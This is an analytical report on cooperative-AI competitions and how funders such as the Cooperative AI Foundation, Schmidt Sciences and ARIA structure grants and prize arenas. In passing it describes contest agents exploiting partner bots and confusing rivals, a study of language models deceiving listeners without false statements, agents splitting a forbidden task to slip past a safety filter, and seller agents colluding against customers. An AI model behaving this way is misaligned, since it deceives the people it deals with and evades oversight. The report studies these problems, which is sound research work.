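High scores with unfamiliar partners didn't show that agents cooperated with them. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background bots with low rewards, especially when the team had written its agents' rules by hand. The top two teams also did very well in a few games and badly in others. The organisers had assumed that trained agents wouldn't exploit the difference between their own group and the bots, and hadn't allowed for hand-written agents. They now recommend ranking teams on each game separately, making the scenarios more varied and using several measures of social welfare.

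A later analysis, *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), supports this criticism. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the cooperative skills it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and the analysis used these labels and the scores to estimate which skills each entry had. The top entries did best where these skills weren't needed, and some lower-ranked entries seemed better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The estimates are rough, because only seven of the 16 labels were usable and some of those applied to few scenarios.

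### The Concordia Contest

The following year's contest used language-model agents in Concordia, the text-based library in which a model acts as referee. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, counts 197 participants and 878 submissions, which include repeated attempts by the same teams. Twenty-five teams submitted a final agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* offered $10,000 in prizes, as well as travel grants and $50,000 in computing credits for people from under-resourced or underrepresented groups.

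Every agent used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote only the code around it, which determined what the agent remembered and what it asked the model. A team therefore couldn't win by paying for a better model. The agents faced five kinds of situation:

- friends choosing a pub together when one might unexpectedly be closed;
- merchants haggling over fruit;
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders;
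- workers deciding whether to strike;
- reality-show contestants playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, with time to talk before they choose.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports the results. The final test had 14 hidden scenarios, in which the agent under test made up either most of the group or a small part of it. Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five did clearly better than the organisers' baseline, the "rational agent". Agents had particular trouble in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, and each of these demands lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

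The organisers ranked agents by Elo rating, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will do better than the other. The top five then played each other and the baseline in a final.

| Agent | Rating in the first round | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
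| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Baseline | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

The winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground among the other agents while also considering its own expected profit. The first-round leader, in2ai_megamind, had several "expert" personalities and picked the one it estimated would best counter its opponents. One final with six agents is weak evidence that seeking common ground works better with strong partners.

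The first-round order of the top five also meant little. In that round, in2ai_megamind led taehun_cgcal by 24 points, which corresponds to only a 53% chance of doing better in any one comparison. In the final, taehun_cgcal led by 128 points, which corresponds to a 68% chance. Three other ranking methods also put taehun_cgcal first in the final, but they differed from the point ratings on last place, putting the baseline there and in2ai_megamind fourth.

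Several entrants reported that their agents had scored much higher in development than in the final test, which suggests that the entrants had overfitted them to the practice scenarios. The organisers also changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, and Gemma 2 sometimes produced no relevant output. The scores come from a small 2024 model, so they are poor evidence of how well current agents cooperate.

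Some teams worked against their rivals. A few disguised their agents' names to make their methods harder to copy. One team, which described the contest as "zero-sum", built an agent that repeated its opponents' stated actions in altered form to confuse them. The ranking was zero-sum, because one team could move up only if another moved down, but the organisers had designed most of the scenarios to reward mutual gain.

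### How rankings reward spite

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld argues that rewarding entrants by rank gives them a reason to harm each other. Suppose an entrant and a rival are tied for first place with 100 points, and each can give up 1 point to lower the other's score by 5. The table shows their final scores, with the entrant's score first.

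| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant holds back** | 100, 100 | 95, 99 |
| **Entrant attacks** | 99, 95 | 94, 94 |

If the organisers paid entrants in proportion to their points, an attacker would always lose 1 point and gain nothing. With a prize for first place, attacking turns a tie into a win, or a defeat into a tie. Both rivals therefore attack and end up tied at 94, so the prize has created a social dilemma that the game didn't otherwise contain.

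Oesterheld thinks the incentive to hurt rivals matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. It could matter more in complex games. The incentive also weakens as the number of entrants grows, because a randomly chosen opponent is less likely to be a close rival. But if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, they have a strong incentive to hurt each other even in a large tournament.

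Paying entrants in proportion to their points would remove the incentive, but people would then earn money just for entering, and an entry fee to prevent this might bring the contest under gambling law. Organisers also have little control over prestige, which often matters more than the money.

Oesterheld's remedy is to divide the entrants at random into two groups. Each agent plays only against agents from the other group, and the organisers rank it only against agents in its own. If the two rivals in the example are in the same group, they never meet. If they are in different groups, neither can gain a place by lowering the other's score, so attacking would only lose the attacker a point.

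Splitting the entrants into two groups means that the organisers learn less about each agent. In an ordinary tournament with 40 entrants, each agent faces 39 opponents. Oesterheld puts the number after the split at 19, though two equal groups would give each agent 20. With only 20 opponents, the uncertainty due to which opponents an agent happens to face is about 40% larger.

Outsiders could also restore the incentive to harm rivals by naming an unofficial winner, if entrants care about that title. If the organisers publish the agents' code, anyone can run a full tournament and announce a single winner. If they publish only the scores, someone can still name the highest scorer across both groups as the overall winner.

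The organisers could instead publish only how far each agent finished behind the leader of its group, but even this may reveal too much. Suppose a program that always defects finishes 60 points behind the leader in one group and 50 behind in the other. If it earned about the same total in both, the first group's leader must have earned about 10 points more than the second's. Publishing only the order of finish would hide this, but it would also hide how far the runner-up finished behind the leader.

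Splitting the entrants into separate groups would have been most useful in the Concordia final, where the finalists played the agents they were ranked against, though the published results don't show whether any of them acted out of spite. Splitting would not have fixed the Melting Pot contest, where teams' agents played the organisers' bots instead of each other. The winning agents in that contest attacked outsiders to gain territory, and the scoring didn't count the harm. A contest between entrants' agents may therefore need to use separate groups to discourage spite and also include the partners' welfare in the score to discourage exploitation.

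### What the contests left behind

Axelrod's tournaments show how much later research depends on keeping the code. The programs from the first tournament are lost. Those from the second survive, but the final code that ran the contest doesn't. Knight and colleagues found that a bug in the second tournament's runner-up could carry information from one match to the next. With the bug fixed, the program came 12th in their reruns. Without the original tournament code, they couldn't tell whether the bug had affected Axelrod's results.

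*An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) describes a free software library that grew out of this line of work. The library had 136 strategies at the time and now has more than 200, which researchers can use as ready-made opponents. Researchers still cite the tournaments heavily. Rapoport and colleagues quote Axelrod as saying that the rate of citations had not peaked after thirty years.

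The more recent contests have more complete records. The Melting Pot organisers said they would publish all 51 hidden scenarios, and the winning team has put its code online. Tešić and colleagues have released the data and code for their analysis, so others can check which skills the scores reflect. The Concordia organisers have released the contest version of the software and the agents' code. Because Gemma 2's weights are public, another group could repeat the contest with the original model. The group could also run the same agents on a current model to see which designs still help.

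Once hidden scenarios are public, they can't serve as a fair test for new agents, because developers can tune their agents to them. They are still useful for checking old results and for practice. Publishing everything also makes it easier for outsiders to undo Oesterheld's remedy, but it still seems worthwhile, since an unofficial ranking does less damage than an experiment nobody can repeat. Organisers of newer prize competitions, such as the UK's Scaling Trust Arena, could publish the entries and write new hidden scenarios for each round.

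## How has the Cooperative AI Foundation structured its grants?

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a specialist funder, began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, since renamed Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* (2025). From the start, it planned to fund new benchmark environments and metrics, as well as scholarships, workshops and seminars. It looks for work that is important, tractable and unlikely to happen without its support. Shared software fits the last criterion well, because the laboratory that builds an environment bears the cost while other laboratories benefit.

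### From laboratories to environments

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first grants paid for people at new university labs. It gave $500,000 for 2021–2025 to set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, led by Vincent Conitzer. The Foundation said in its original announcement that its donor would give FOCAL another $3 million, which would make the Foundation's own grant a seventh of the total. It also gave £166,370 for 2021–2023 to help start the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) at Oxford by paying for its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt.

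Later grants mostly supported single projects. Apart from the grant for the Melting Pot contest, three had an environment or a measure as a main product:

| Project | Amount | Years | Intended product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and negotiation in language models (University of Washington and Berkeley) | $450,000 | 2023–2025 | A benchmark for conversations between language models and people |
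| Measuring cooperation (University of Michigan) | $347,424 | 2024–2026 | Standard measures for reinforcement-learning and language-model agents |
| Emergent norms (University of Washington) | $293,574 | 2024–2026 | Environments such as GovSim, the fishing simulation |

These three grants total about $1.09 million, roughly a third of the about $3.1 million in the Cooperative AI Foundation's December 2024 list of 12 grants in three currencies. The rest of the money went mainly to theory, algorithms and psychology, including $500,000 for a Stanford project on how people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another.

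### What the grants produced

The negotiation grant has produced a measure of deception. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had language models talk to each other in four situations, such as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house. Their measure, "belief misalignment", tracks how far the listener's beliefs move from the truth. Let $\phi_i$ be 1 if the house has feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, let $b_i$ be the probability that the buyer gives to that feature, and let $n$ be the number of messages from the seller. The score before rescaling is

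$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i |\phi_i - b_i^{\text{end}}| - \sum_i |\phi_i - b_i^{\text{start}}|\right)$$

Suppose a house is small and has no garage, and the buyer first thinks that a large interior and a garage are each 50% likely. After four messages from the seller, the buyer thinks each is 90% likely. The buyer's total error has risen from 1 to 1.8, so the score is 0.8/4 = 0.2. The score captures sellers who mislead without saying anything false, which a count of false statements would miss. But a seller who takes eight messages to create the same false beliefs scores only 0.1, so sellers can lower their score by deceiving more slowly.

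Belief misalignment correlated with human ratings of deception at 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the next best measure. The ratings covered only 60 dialogues, so the difference could be due to chance. Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a small model to lower its belief misalignment, and it scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard version. Its average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though rewards for both versions varied a lot between dialogues. The researchers used the same measure for training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to score well on that measure.

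The code is public, but the paper covers only part of what the grant described. The grant was for a benchmark with people, but the listeners in the paper's experiments are language models. The grant was also meant to cover moral reasoning and modelling other agents. No output from the Michigan project appears to be public yet.

GovSim has been the most successful of the three as shared infrastructure. Other researchers have repeated its experiments, and two papers from this summer still build on it. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs newer models in GovSim with its original metrics, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends it to self-governance. The Foundation was only partly responsible for this success. The GovSim paper, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), also acknowledges German,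 Swiss and American funders, and it came out in April of the grant's first year, so much of the work probably predates the grant.

Funding individual researchers can also produce a benchmark. Tewolde and colleagues thank the Foundation in CoopEval's acknowledgements for supporting several of them, including Conitzer. Tewolde also holds one of the Foundation's PhD fellowships. CoopEval isn't among the environment grants above, so counting only those grants would understate the Foundation's contribution to benchmarks.

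### The 2024 programme

In 2024 the Foundation opened a regular grant programme with four application deadlines. It kept the scope deliberately broad, in line with its published strategy of trying many activities, learning what worked and then making "bolder bets" (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024).

The results disappointed the Foundation. In *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024), Cecilia Elena Tilli reports that the Foundation funded three proposals for a total of about £660,000. This was less than half of its budget for the year, which must therefore have been more than £1.3 million. Two more projects, together worth about £170,000, were still being revised. A large majority of proposals were out of scope, and many of the others didn't match the Foundation's priorities. Tilli calls this a failure of communication on the Foundation's part.

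Reviewing also took a lot of work. Staff sent doubtful proposals on to the next stage instead of rejecting them, and gave many rejected applicants detailed feedback. Applicants often read this feedback as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that had almost no chance of being funded, while several applicants with promising ideas never reapplied. The outside researchers who made the final recommendations were mostly volunteers with other priorities, and they changed from round to round, so they had little chance to learn from earlier decisions.

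The Foundation changed the programme to address each of these problems:

| Problem in 2024 | Change for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Most proposals were out of scope | Applicants must choose from a list of research areas |
| Every applicant wrote a full proposal, and none won funding without conditions or revisions | Applicants first send up to two pages; those on a shortlist write a full proposal and can revise it after review |
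| The Foundation needed time for these exchanges | Two rounds a year instead of four |
| The Foundation found too few good projects to fund | A new early-career track offers up to £100,000 for up to 12 months |
| Outside advisors made recommendations without continuity or direct accountability | Staff make the recommendations; advisors review them and can add their own |
| Reviewers spent too long on weak proposals | Staff reject more proposals early and accept that some rejections will be mistakes |
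| Feedback took time and encouraged hopeless resubmissions | Few rejected applicants get feedback |

On the early-career track, reviewers also consider how much a grant would help a promising researcher's career. Each project on this track is mainly the work of one person.

Tilli argues that the Foundation could accept more mistaken rejections, even though it couldn't spend its budget, because it was short of reviewers' time. In Tilli's view, it could cut the resources spent on early review by about 40% while losing very few good proposals. For example, if 100 applications each took eight hours of early review, the cut would free 320 hours, enough to give ten finalists 32 hours each. This is a sensible trade if most promising proposals need improvement before they can be funded.

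Tilli adds that exceptional proposals are easy to identify and so unlikely to be lost. This claim is hard to check because nobody sees what rejected projects would have achieved. It also seems less convincing for infrastructure than for theory, since a plan to repair and document an existing environment may look unexceptional but save dozens of laboratories time.

Giving staff more control may also reduce conflicts of interest. The Foundation's website lists Conitzer, Jakob Foerster of FLAIR and Natasha Jaques, who co-leads the negotiation project, as advisors, and Akbir Khan as an affiliate. Grants to these four and their co-leaders account for over a third of the money in the December 2024 list, though the list doesn't show who was already an advisor when they applied. Staff and trustees could not apply in 2025, but advisors still could, with external reviewers playing an important role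 in assessing their proposals.

### The terms for 2025

Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a notice to the university's researchers, lists the eight areas. Two had high priority, and both were about evaluation: understanding and measuring the capabilities that matter for cooperation, and doing the same for propensities. The other six were:

- incentives for AI agents to cooperate;
- AI that helps people cooperate;
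- collusion;
- monitoring and controlling changing networks of agents;
- transparency and unequal information;
- multi-agent security.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025), projects could last up to two years and had no fixed maximum budget, but the Foundation wouldn't process requests for less than £10,000. Overhead, which covers a university's general costs, could add at most 10% to a project's direct costs. Past grants had ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median near £150,000. ICTworks (2024) gives the same range and median in a notice for the July 2024 deadline, so these figures predate the 2025 grants.

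The call gave lower priority to work on fully cooperative settings, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Technical and Methodological Guidelines* say the Foundation doesn't expect to fund such work at all, or any work in which agents share rewards. The reason is that no one will control how every deployed agent is trained, so methods have to work for agents that pursue their own interests. A new kitchen for Overcooked or a better Hanabi bot would therefore be a poor fit. The guidelines also warn that many proposals using multi-agent reinforcement learning failed because reviewers doubted that the results would generalise or scale.

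The Cooperative AI Foundation asked researchers to look for propensities that lead to mutual benefit even when exploiters are present, rather than for generosity alone. Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* points out that few people would deploy an agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because others could exploit it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* (2025) ask applicants to describe the partners that agents will meet and to justify building a new benchmark instead of extending an existing one. Applicants must also explain how they will keep better models from quickly reaching the top score, perhaps by making the difficulty adjustable. In GovSim, for example, if the remaining fish population grew by only half each month instead of doubling, the sustainable catch from a full lake would fall from 10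 tonnes per agent to about 6.7. Researchers could keep changing the growth rate so that agents can't rely on a memorised answer.

### Who keeps the software working?

An environment can also become useless because the software around it changes. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that GovSim's public code had outdated dependencies (other software it needs to run) and broken setup files only about a year after the original paper. GovSim's developers fixed the setup files when Curvo and colleagues contacted them, which was easier because the project was still active.

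Under the benchmark guidelines, applicants are asked to explain how a test will stay difficult, but not who will maintain it. Two pages leave little room for a maintenance plan after describing the environment, partners and scoring, but this is a minor problem because reviewers can ask for a plan at the second stage. The two-year limit is more serious. A team might spend the first year building an environment and the second running experiments, so the money would end just as other groups started using the environment.

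Maintenance is cheap but awkward to fund under these rules. If a programmer costs £80,000 a year and upkeep takes a tenth of their time, a year of maintenance costs £8,000, which is below the Foundation's minimum grant. Two years would cost £16,000, but the call is for research projects, and the Foundation prefers those that test a hypothesis. The 10% limit on overhead doesn't leave much for upkeep either. In a £150,000 grant, overhead comes to at most about £13,600, and the university has other uses for it.

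Under the 2025 rules, the best way to fund upkeep is probably to combine it with new research. The Foundation encourages applicants to extend existing benchmarks, so a team could repair GovSim while adding a new kind of resource. This approach works only while someone has a new research idea for the environment. A simple remedy would be a small maintenance fund, open to any team and paid out when outside groups confirm that the software still runs.

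The minimum also rules out small replications. Curvo and colleagues had about 70 hours of computing time, cut the runs per model to three when repeating the original experiments, and left out the Claude models because of their cost. They paid for the commercial models themselves. A few hundred or a few thousand pounds might have paid for a more complete check of an environment that the Foundation had helped to fund.

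### Since the 2025 call

The new process seems to have attracted better applications. In a later version of its call, the Cooperative AI Foundation reported a "high volume of strong proposals" and postponed the next deadline to late 2025 or early 2026. In July 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) described five more grants and said it had made another four that year. Three of the five were for projects starting in 2025, which suggests about seven new grants by July, compared with three in all of 2024. But those three were small, at about £150,000 in total. The redesign may not be the only cause, since interest in the field was growing anyway.

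None of the five grants is mainly for building a new environment, but two could produce parts of one. Eugene Vinitsky at New York University received $150,974 to build a varied population of agent strategies and test how quickly an agent can adapt to new teams in Welfare Diplomacy. If the strategies are released, other laboratories could use them as partners in their own tests. Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University received the first early-career grant, about £50,000, to develop ways of measuring AI systems' ability to coerce. The project addresses a question that Dafoe and colleagues left open in 2020.

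The Foundation also planned to organise a community-built suite of benchmarks later in 2025, and warned that it was unlikely to fund proposals that overlapped heavily with the suite. None of its blog posts up to September 2026 has a title announcing such a suite. If the plan has lapsed, the warning may have discouraged others from building something similar.

In November 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* recommended testing agents for the properties that affect outcomes, as the LessWrong post on the Prisoner's Dilemma did. In one of its examples, from GovSim, agents sustained the resource for longer when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone took too much. But the prompt also told them the largest catch that wouldn't shrink the stock, so some of the benefit may have come from that number.

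The Foundation still funds people as well as projects. According to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), it chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants. One will build a multi-agent testbed with "honeypot" agents, which act as bait to reveal whether other agents are willing to collude.

When the Foundation advertised for its first chief executive in spring 2026, it said that its activities, research priorities and understanding of cooperative AI might need to change because advanced agents were entering society much sooner than expected. The new chief executive is also responsible for finding a wider range of donors (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Chief Executive Officer*, 2026). Brigit Goebelbecker, previously at the UK AI Security Institute, was due to start in October (Fernández Ashman, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, 2026). By then the Foundation had joined larger funders in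 the June 2026 call, which offers up to $10 million, two-thirds of the commitment the Foundation started with.

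## How do the larger programmes of 2026 divide their money?

The joint call of June 2026 offers up to $10 million to research teams worldwide. Scaling Trust, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has £49.8 million and set out to spend more than a third of it on one competition platform and its prizes. ARIA is also behind the joint call, along with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm.

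### The joint call's terms

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for a pilot study or other focused project, or for $300,000 to $1 million for a more ambitious one. Projects last one or two years. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000.

Running the models could use up most of a smaller grant. The comparison of four sets of market rules described earlier, with 1,000 agents and 30 runs of each set, would cost $240,000. Schmidt Sciences lets universities take up to 10% of an award for overhead, so a $300,000 grant could leave only $30,000 for staff after both expenses.

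A university or other non-profit must lead each project, though companies can join as partners. Independent researchers can apply if they find a non-profit to manage the money. Teams can be based anywhere, but an institution outside the US may have to wait up to 90 days while a third-party service checks that it counts as a charity under US law.

### Why testbeds come first

Schmidt Sciences divides the research agenda into four clusters:

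- **Sandboxes and testbeds** covers realistic platforms for running many agents.
- **The science of agent networks** is about how the traits of individual agents shape what a whole population does. One question is whether a population can change abruptly as it grows, as water does when it freezes. Another is whether several agents can do something dangerous that none could do alone, for example by splitting a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless to a safety filter.
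- **Agent infrastructure** covers the shared systems that let agents identify themselves, build reputations and make binding commitments.
- **Multi-agent oversight and control** covers ways to notice, trace and stop unsafe behaviour by groups of deployed agents.

The funders put testbeds first because results in the other clusters are hard to compare without them. Suppose one team finds that its reputation system prevents fraud and another finds that its system doesn't. If each team built its own simulated market, nobody can tell whether the systems or the markets caused the difference. The funders encourage testbed builders to work with teams from the other clusters, and have invited those teams to say what testbeds they need.

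The timetable makes this order difficult to follow. All proposals were due on 8 August 2026, and no project can last more than two years. A team that spends its first year building a testbed will leave the other projects at most a year to use it. The call also doesn't set a share of the money for each cluster, so whether testbeds get priority depends on which proposals the funders choose.

In the infrastructure cluster, the funders want researchers to test and strengthen existing systems such as A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate. They argue that established protocols are hard to replace because each user wants the one everybody else already uses. They are also interested in how agents can make credible promises when no outside authority can enforce them. For example, an agent could hand a decision to a simpler program whose code the other side can check.

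### What the funders exclude

The call lists ten kinds of work that the funders won't support. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Out of scope | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety of a single agent | Protecting one agent from malicious web pages |
| Work mainly meant to make agents more capable | A team of agents that writes software faster |
| Making agents more cooperative but testing them only alone or in pairs | A newly trained agent that plays only two-player games |
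| Solutions that need one principal in charge of every agent | A supervisor program that can shut down any agent in a market |
| AI that helps people cooperate | The Habermas Machine |
| Unequal access to agents, and concentration of power | Giving poorer buyers better negotiating agents |
| Non-technical work | A philosophical essay on group agency |
| Toy systems | The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, without a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents |
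| Standard solutions applied without adapting them to AI | A star-rating system that an agent can escape by copying itself under a new name |
| Commercial product development | A paid marketplace for shopping agents |

The funders say they excluded some of these topics because other programmes already support them, some because they concern individual agents, and others because they fall outside the call's technical focus. AI that helps people cooperate was one of the eight areas in the Cooperative AI Foundation's own 2025 call, so its exclusion here doesn't mean all the funders consider it unimportant.

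The funders say they will reject a project if its main contribution is a system that performs better, however the applicants describe it. This rule about capabilities works for a new agent, but it may be the hardest one to apply to testbeds, because a testbed's effect on capabilities depends on who uses it later. A simulated market realistic enough to reveal how negotiating agents deceive each other is also a good place to train better negotiators.

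### How the funders choose and renew projects

Reviewers consider how well a proposal fits the agenda, its scientific quality, its potential impact, its feasibility, the team and the cost. They also ask whether there is reason to think companies won't solve the problem themselves. Microsoft has already built Magentic Marketplace, so a team that wants to build another simulated market would need to explain what it would offer that companies probably won't. The eighth criterion allows a project's funder to add its own conditions. None of the eight covers who will maintain the software after the project ends.

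Schmidt Sciences pays for multi-year projects one year at a time, and decides on the next year's money after seeing a progress report and accounts. A two-year project with a $600,000 budget might therefore have only $300,000 guaranteed. This makes it harder to hire a researcher for two years, so Schmidt Sciences can pay in advance for such posts if a university's rules require it.

At the end of a testbed's first year, the funder could ask another team to install the software and repeat one experiment, and make the second year's money depend on the result. The published terms don't require this, and refer more generally to progress against the goals in the proposal.

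The funders expected to tell applicants their decisions in autumn 2026. No list of awards appears to be public as of early December.

### How Scaling Trust divides its budget

Scaling Trust aims to build tools that let AI agents deal securely with strangers while respecting their users' wishes. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) breaks this into four steps. Suppose a bakery owner asks an agent to buy flour without revealing how much the bakery can afford:

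1. The agent turns the request into a precise security policy, which says what it may reveal and to whom.
2. It negotiates with the supplier's agent until they have a common policy that both can accept.
3. It chooses or designs a protocol that enforces the policy, perhaps using cryptography.
4. It gives the owner a short, convincing report that the deal followed the protocol.

ARIA splits the programme into three tracks called the Arena, Tooling and Fundamental Research. The Arena is the competition platform. In the table, the plans for grants and prizes come from the February call, and the Arena budget comes from ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), published in March.

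| Use | Planned number | Planned size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling grants | 4–6 teams | £200,000–£2 million | £0.8–12 million |
| Research centres | 3 | about £2–3 million | £6–9 million |
| Smaller research grants | 4–12 teams | about £100,000–£300,000 | £0.4–3.6 million |
| Arena contract | 1 partner | about £10 million | about £10 million |
| Arena prizes | – | – | £8 million initially |

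These plans total £25–43 million. The remaining £7–25 million could cover running costs and the further grants that ARIA plans for mid-2027, when it wants to expand the most promising projects and help companies adopt the tools.

Companies can apply to Scaling Trust on their own, but the joint call accepts them only as partners. ARIA usually requires more than half of a project's spending to be in the UK, but makes exceptions for projects that would strengthen the programme's work there.

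The first awards differ from the plan. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects, one more than the planned maximum. It mentions only two theory teams, while the plan was for seven to fifteen, including the research centres. ARIA doesn't give the size of the awards.

Several of the tooling projects could produce shared research material. ProtoBench, from the RDI Foundation, will evaluate how well agents can audit and verify cryptographic protocols, and a team at Matta will provide data from autonomous manufacturing. Samuele Marro's Dovetail project is about automatically designing rules for interactions between agents. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes the exploratory study that preceded it, in which Marro's team examined whether language-model agents that don't trust each other can draw up contracts and keep to them. That study is close to the contracting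 part of CoopEval.

ARIA is still looking for more teams and now accepts applications at any time, with reviews every three months. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the first round closed on 31 October, and applicants were due to hear by 30 November. ARIA says it may fund nobody in a given round.

### How the Arena is meant to work

In March, ARIA sought a partner to design, build and run the Arena under a 12-month contract, which ARIA could extend to three years. The Arena would host benchmarks and challenges. A benchmark tests one agent, or part of one, on a specific skill, and anyone can download it and run it alone. A challenge is a live session between several agents, each with a task to complete and a security policy to obey.

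In one of ARIA's examples, agents have to find the items that appear in all their private data without revealing anything else. Suppose two agents, each working for a different hospital, need to find which patients the hospitals have in common. If one agent sends its full list, they can complete the task, but it exposes every patient who uses only that hospital. They fail the task if it shares nothing. A cryptographic method called private set intersection can reveal just the overlap, but the instructions don't mention it. The challenge tests whether agents recognise the need for such a method and can use it.

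ARIA planned to give each agent one score for utility, meaning how well it completes its tasks, and another for security, meaning how well it obeys its policies. It also wanted to record how much each agent costs to run and whether it does well across different challenges. ARIA suggested plotting utility and security on the same graph, which shows the trade-off clearly but doesn't identify a winner. A £1 million prize needs one, and the choice of formula can decide who it is. In this invented example, the last two columns combine the two scores by averaging them and by multiplying them:

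| Agent | Tasks completed | Sessions without a breach | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Cautious | 55% | 100% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Silent | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

The cautious agent ranks first if the scores are averaged, and the balanced agent if they are multiplied. Averaging also gives half marks to an agent that never does anything. Multiplying avoids that problem, but it ranks an agent that leaks data in a quarter of its sessions above one that never leaks any. ARIA said in March that it expected to refine the scoring with its partner and the contestants.

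Some entrants would act as red teams, whose only aim is to make other agents break their policies. A security score therefore depends on the attackers' skill, just as a cooperation score depends on the partners. ARIA planned to enter its own red team and agent as baselines. If it keeps both unchanged from quarter to quarter, it can tell whether agents have become more secure or the outside attackers have become weaker.

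Paid attackers could bring back the spite problem that Oesterheld describes in ordinary tournaments. If a company can enter both an agent and a red team, it can use the red team to lower its rivals' security scores. The simplest remedy would be to leave a company's attacks on its direct competitors out of the ranking. In its request, ARIA asks the partner to propose defences against other kinds of cheating, including fake leaderboard accounts and theft of other entrants' code.

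The two main scores also leave out the other side's welfare, as the Melting Pot contest's ranking did. Two sellers' agents could complete their tasks and keep all their secrets while agreeing to overcharge customers. An individual challenge can correct for this through its task, as in ARIA's proposed challenge that requires agents to reach a mutually beneficial agreement within a limited time or number of tokens. But the Arena mainly tests secure dealing, and cooperation counts only to the extent that each challenge rewards it.

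### How long would the prize money last?

ARIA planned to set aside £250,000 a quarter for prizes in individual challenges, plus a £1 million grand prize for each season. Its February roadmap treats a season as a quarter, so each season would cost £1.25 million and the initial £8 million pool would last six seasons, with £500,000 left over. That would cover the roadmap's test season, the four seasons after it, and one season of the final phase. If ARIA held only one season a year, it would spend £2 million a year and the pool would last four years.

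Teams that compete for the £1 million grand prize risk losing money. If 20 equally good teams each spend £100,000 on preparing, ARIA gets £2 million of work for £1 million, but each team wins back only £50,000 on average. Only teams that can afford the loss, or have another reason to take part, will want to enter. ARIA hopes to lower the cost of entering by funding open-source "basic agents" that anyone can build on.

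### From online challenges to a physical site

The Arena has changed a good deal since March. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* now describes it as a physical site in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA is building the site with Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench Arena; BT6, a group of AI hackers; and Amodo Design, an engineering firm.

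| | March 2026 request | Current plan |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | Online, with simulations and robots to follow | A physical site in the UK |
| What agents do | A range of challenges, from timed negotiations to running a business | Run organisations in a small economy |
| Who builds it | One partner | ARIA with three partners |
| Full launch | October 2026 | Early 2027 |
| Prizes | £250,000 a quarter and £1 million a season, provisionally | A "multi-million pound prize pool" |

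The current plan starts close to where the March plan was meant to end. ARIA had intended to learn from early results, then choose one open-ended challenge as the programme's long-term goal. One possibility it listed was an "autonomous business" that sells a physical product. Andon Labs' experience may help explain the shift. The company has built simulated vending machines and a benchmark for robots that make household deliveries, according to a profile by AI Engineer.

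A small real economy should reveal problems that a short online task misses, such as a supplier that fails to deliver or a customer who complains. It is also slower and harder to repeat. If a business goes bankrupt after two months because a machine broke at a bad moment, ARIA can't rerun those two months repeatedly to see how often that happens. Another laboratory could copy the software but not the building or its customers. Like other open-world evaluations, the site will reveal failures but not how common they are, unless ARIA also runs the same agents many times in a simulated version.

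If organisations are scored only on profit, agents will also have a reason to collude. ARIA has released an initial specification and asked for comments, so the score could still include customers' losses.

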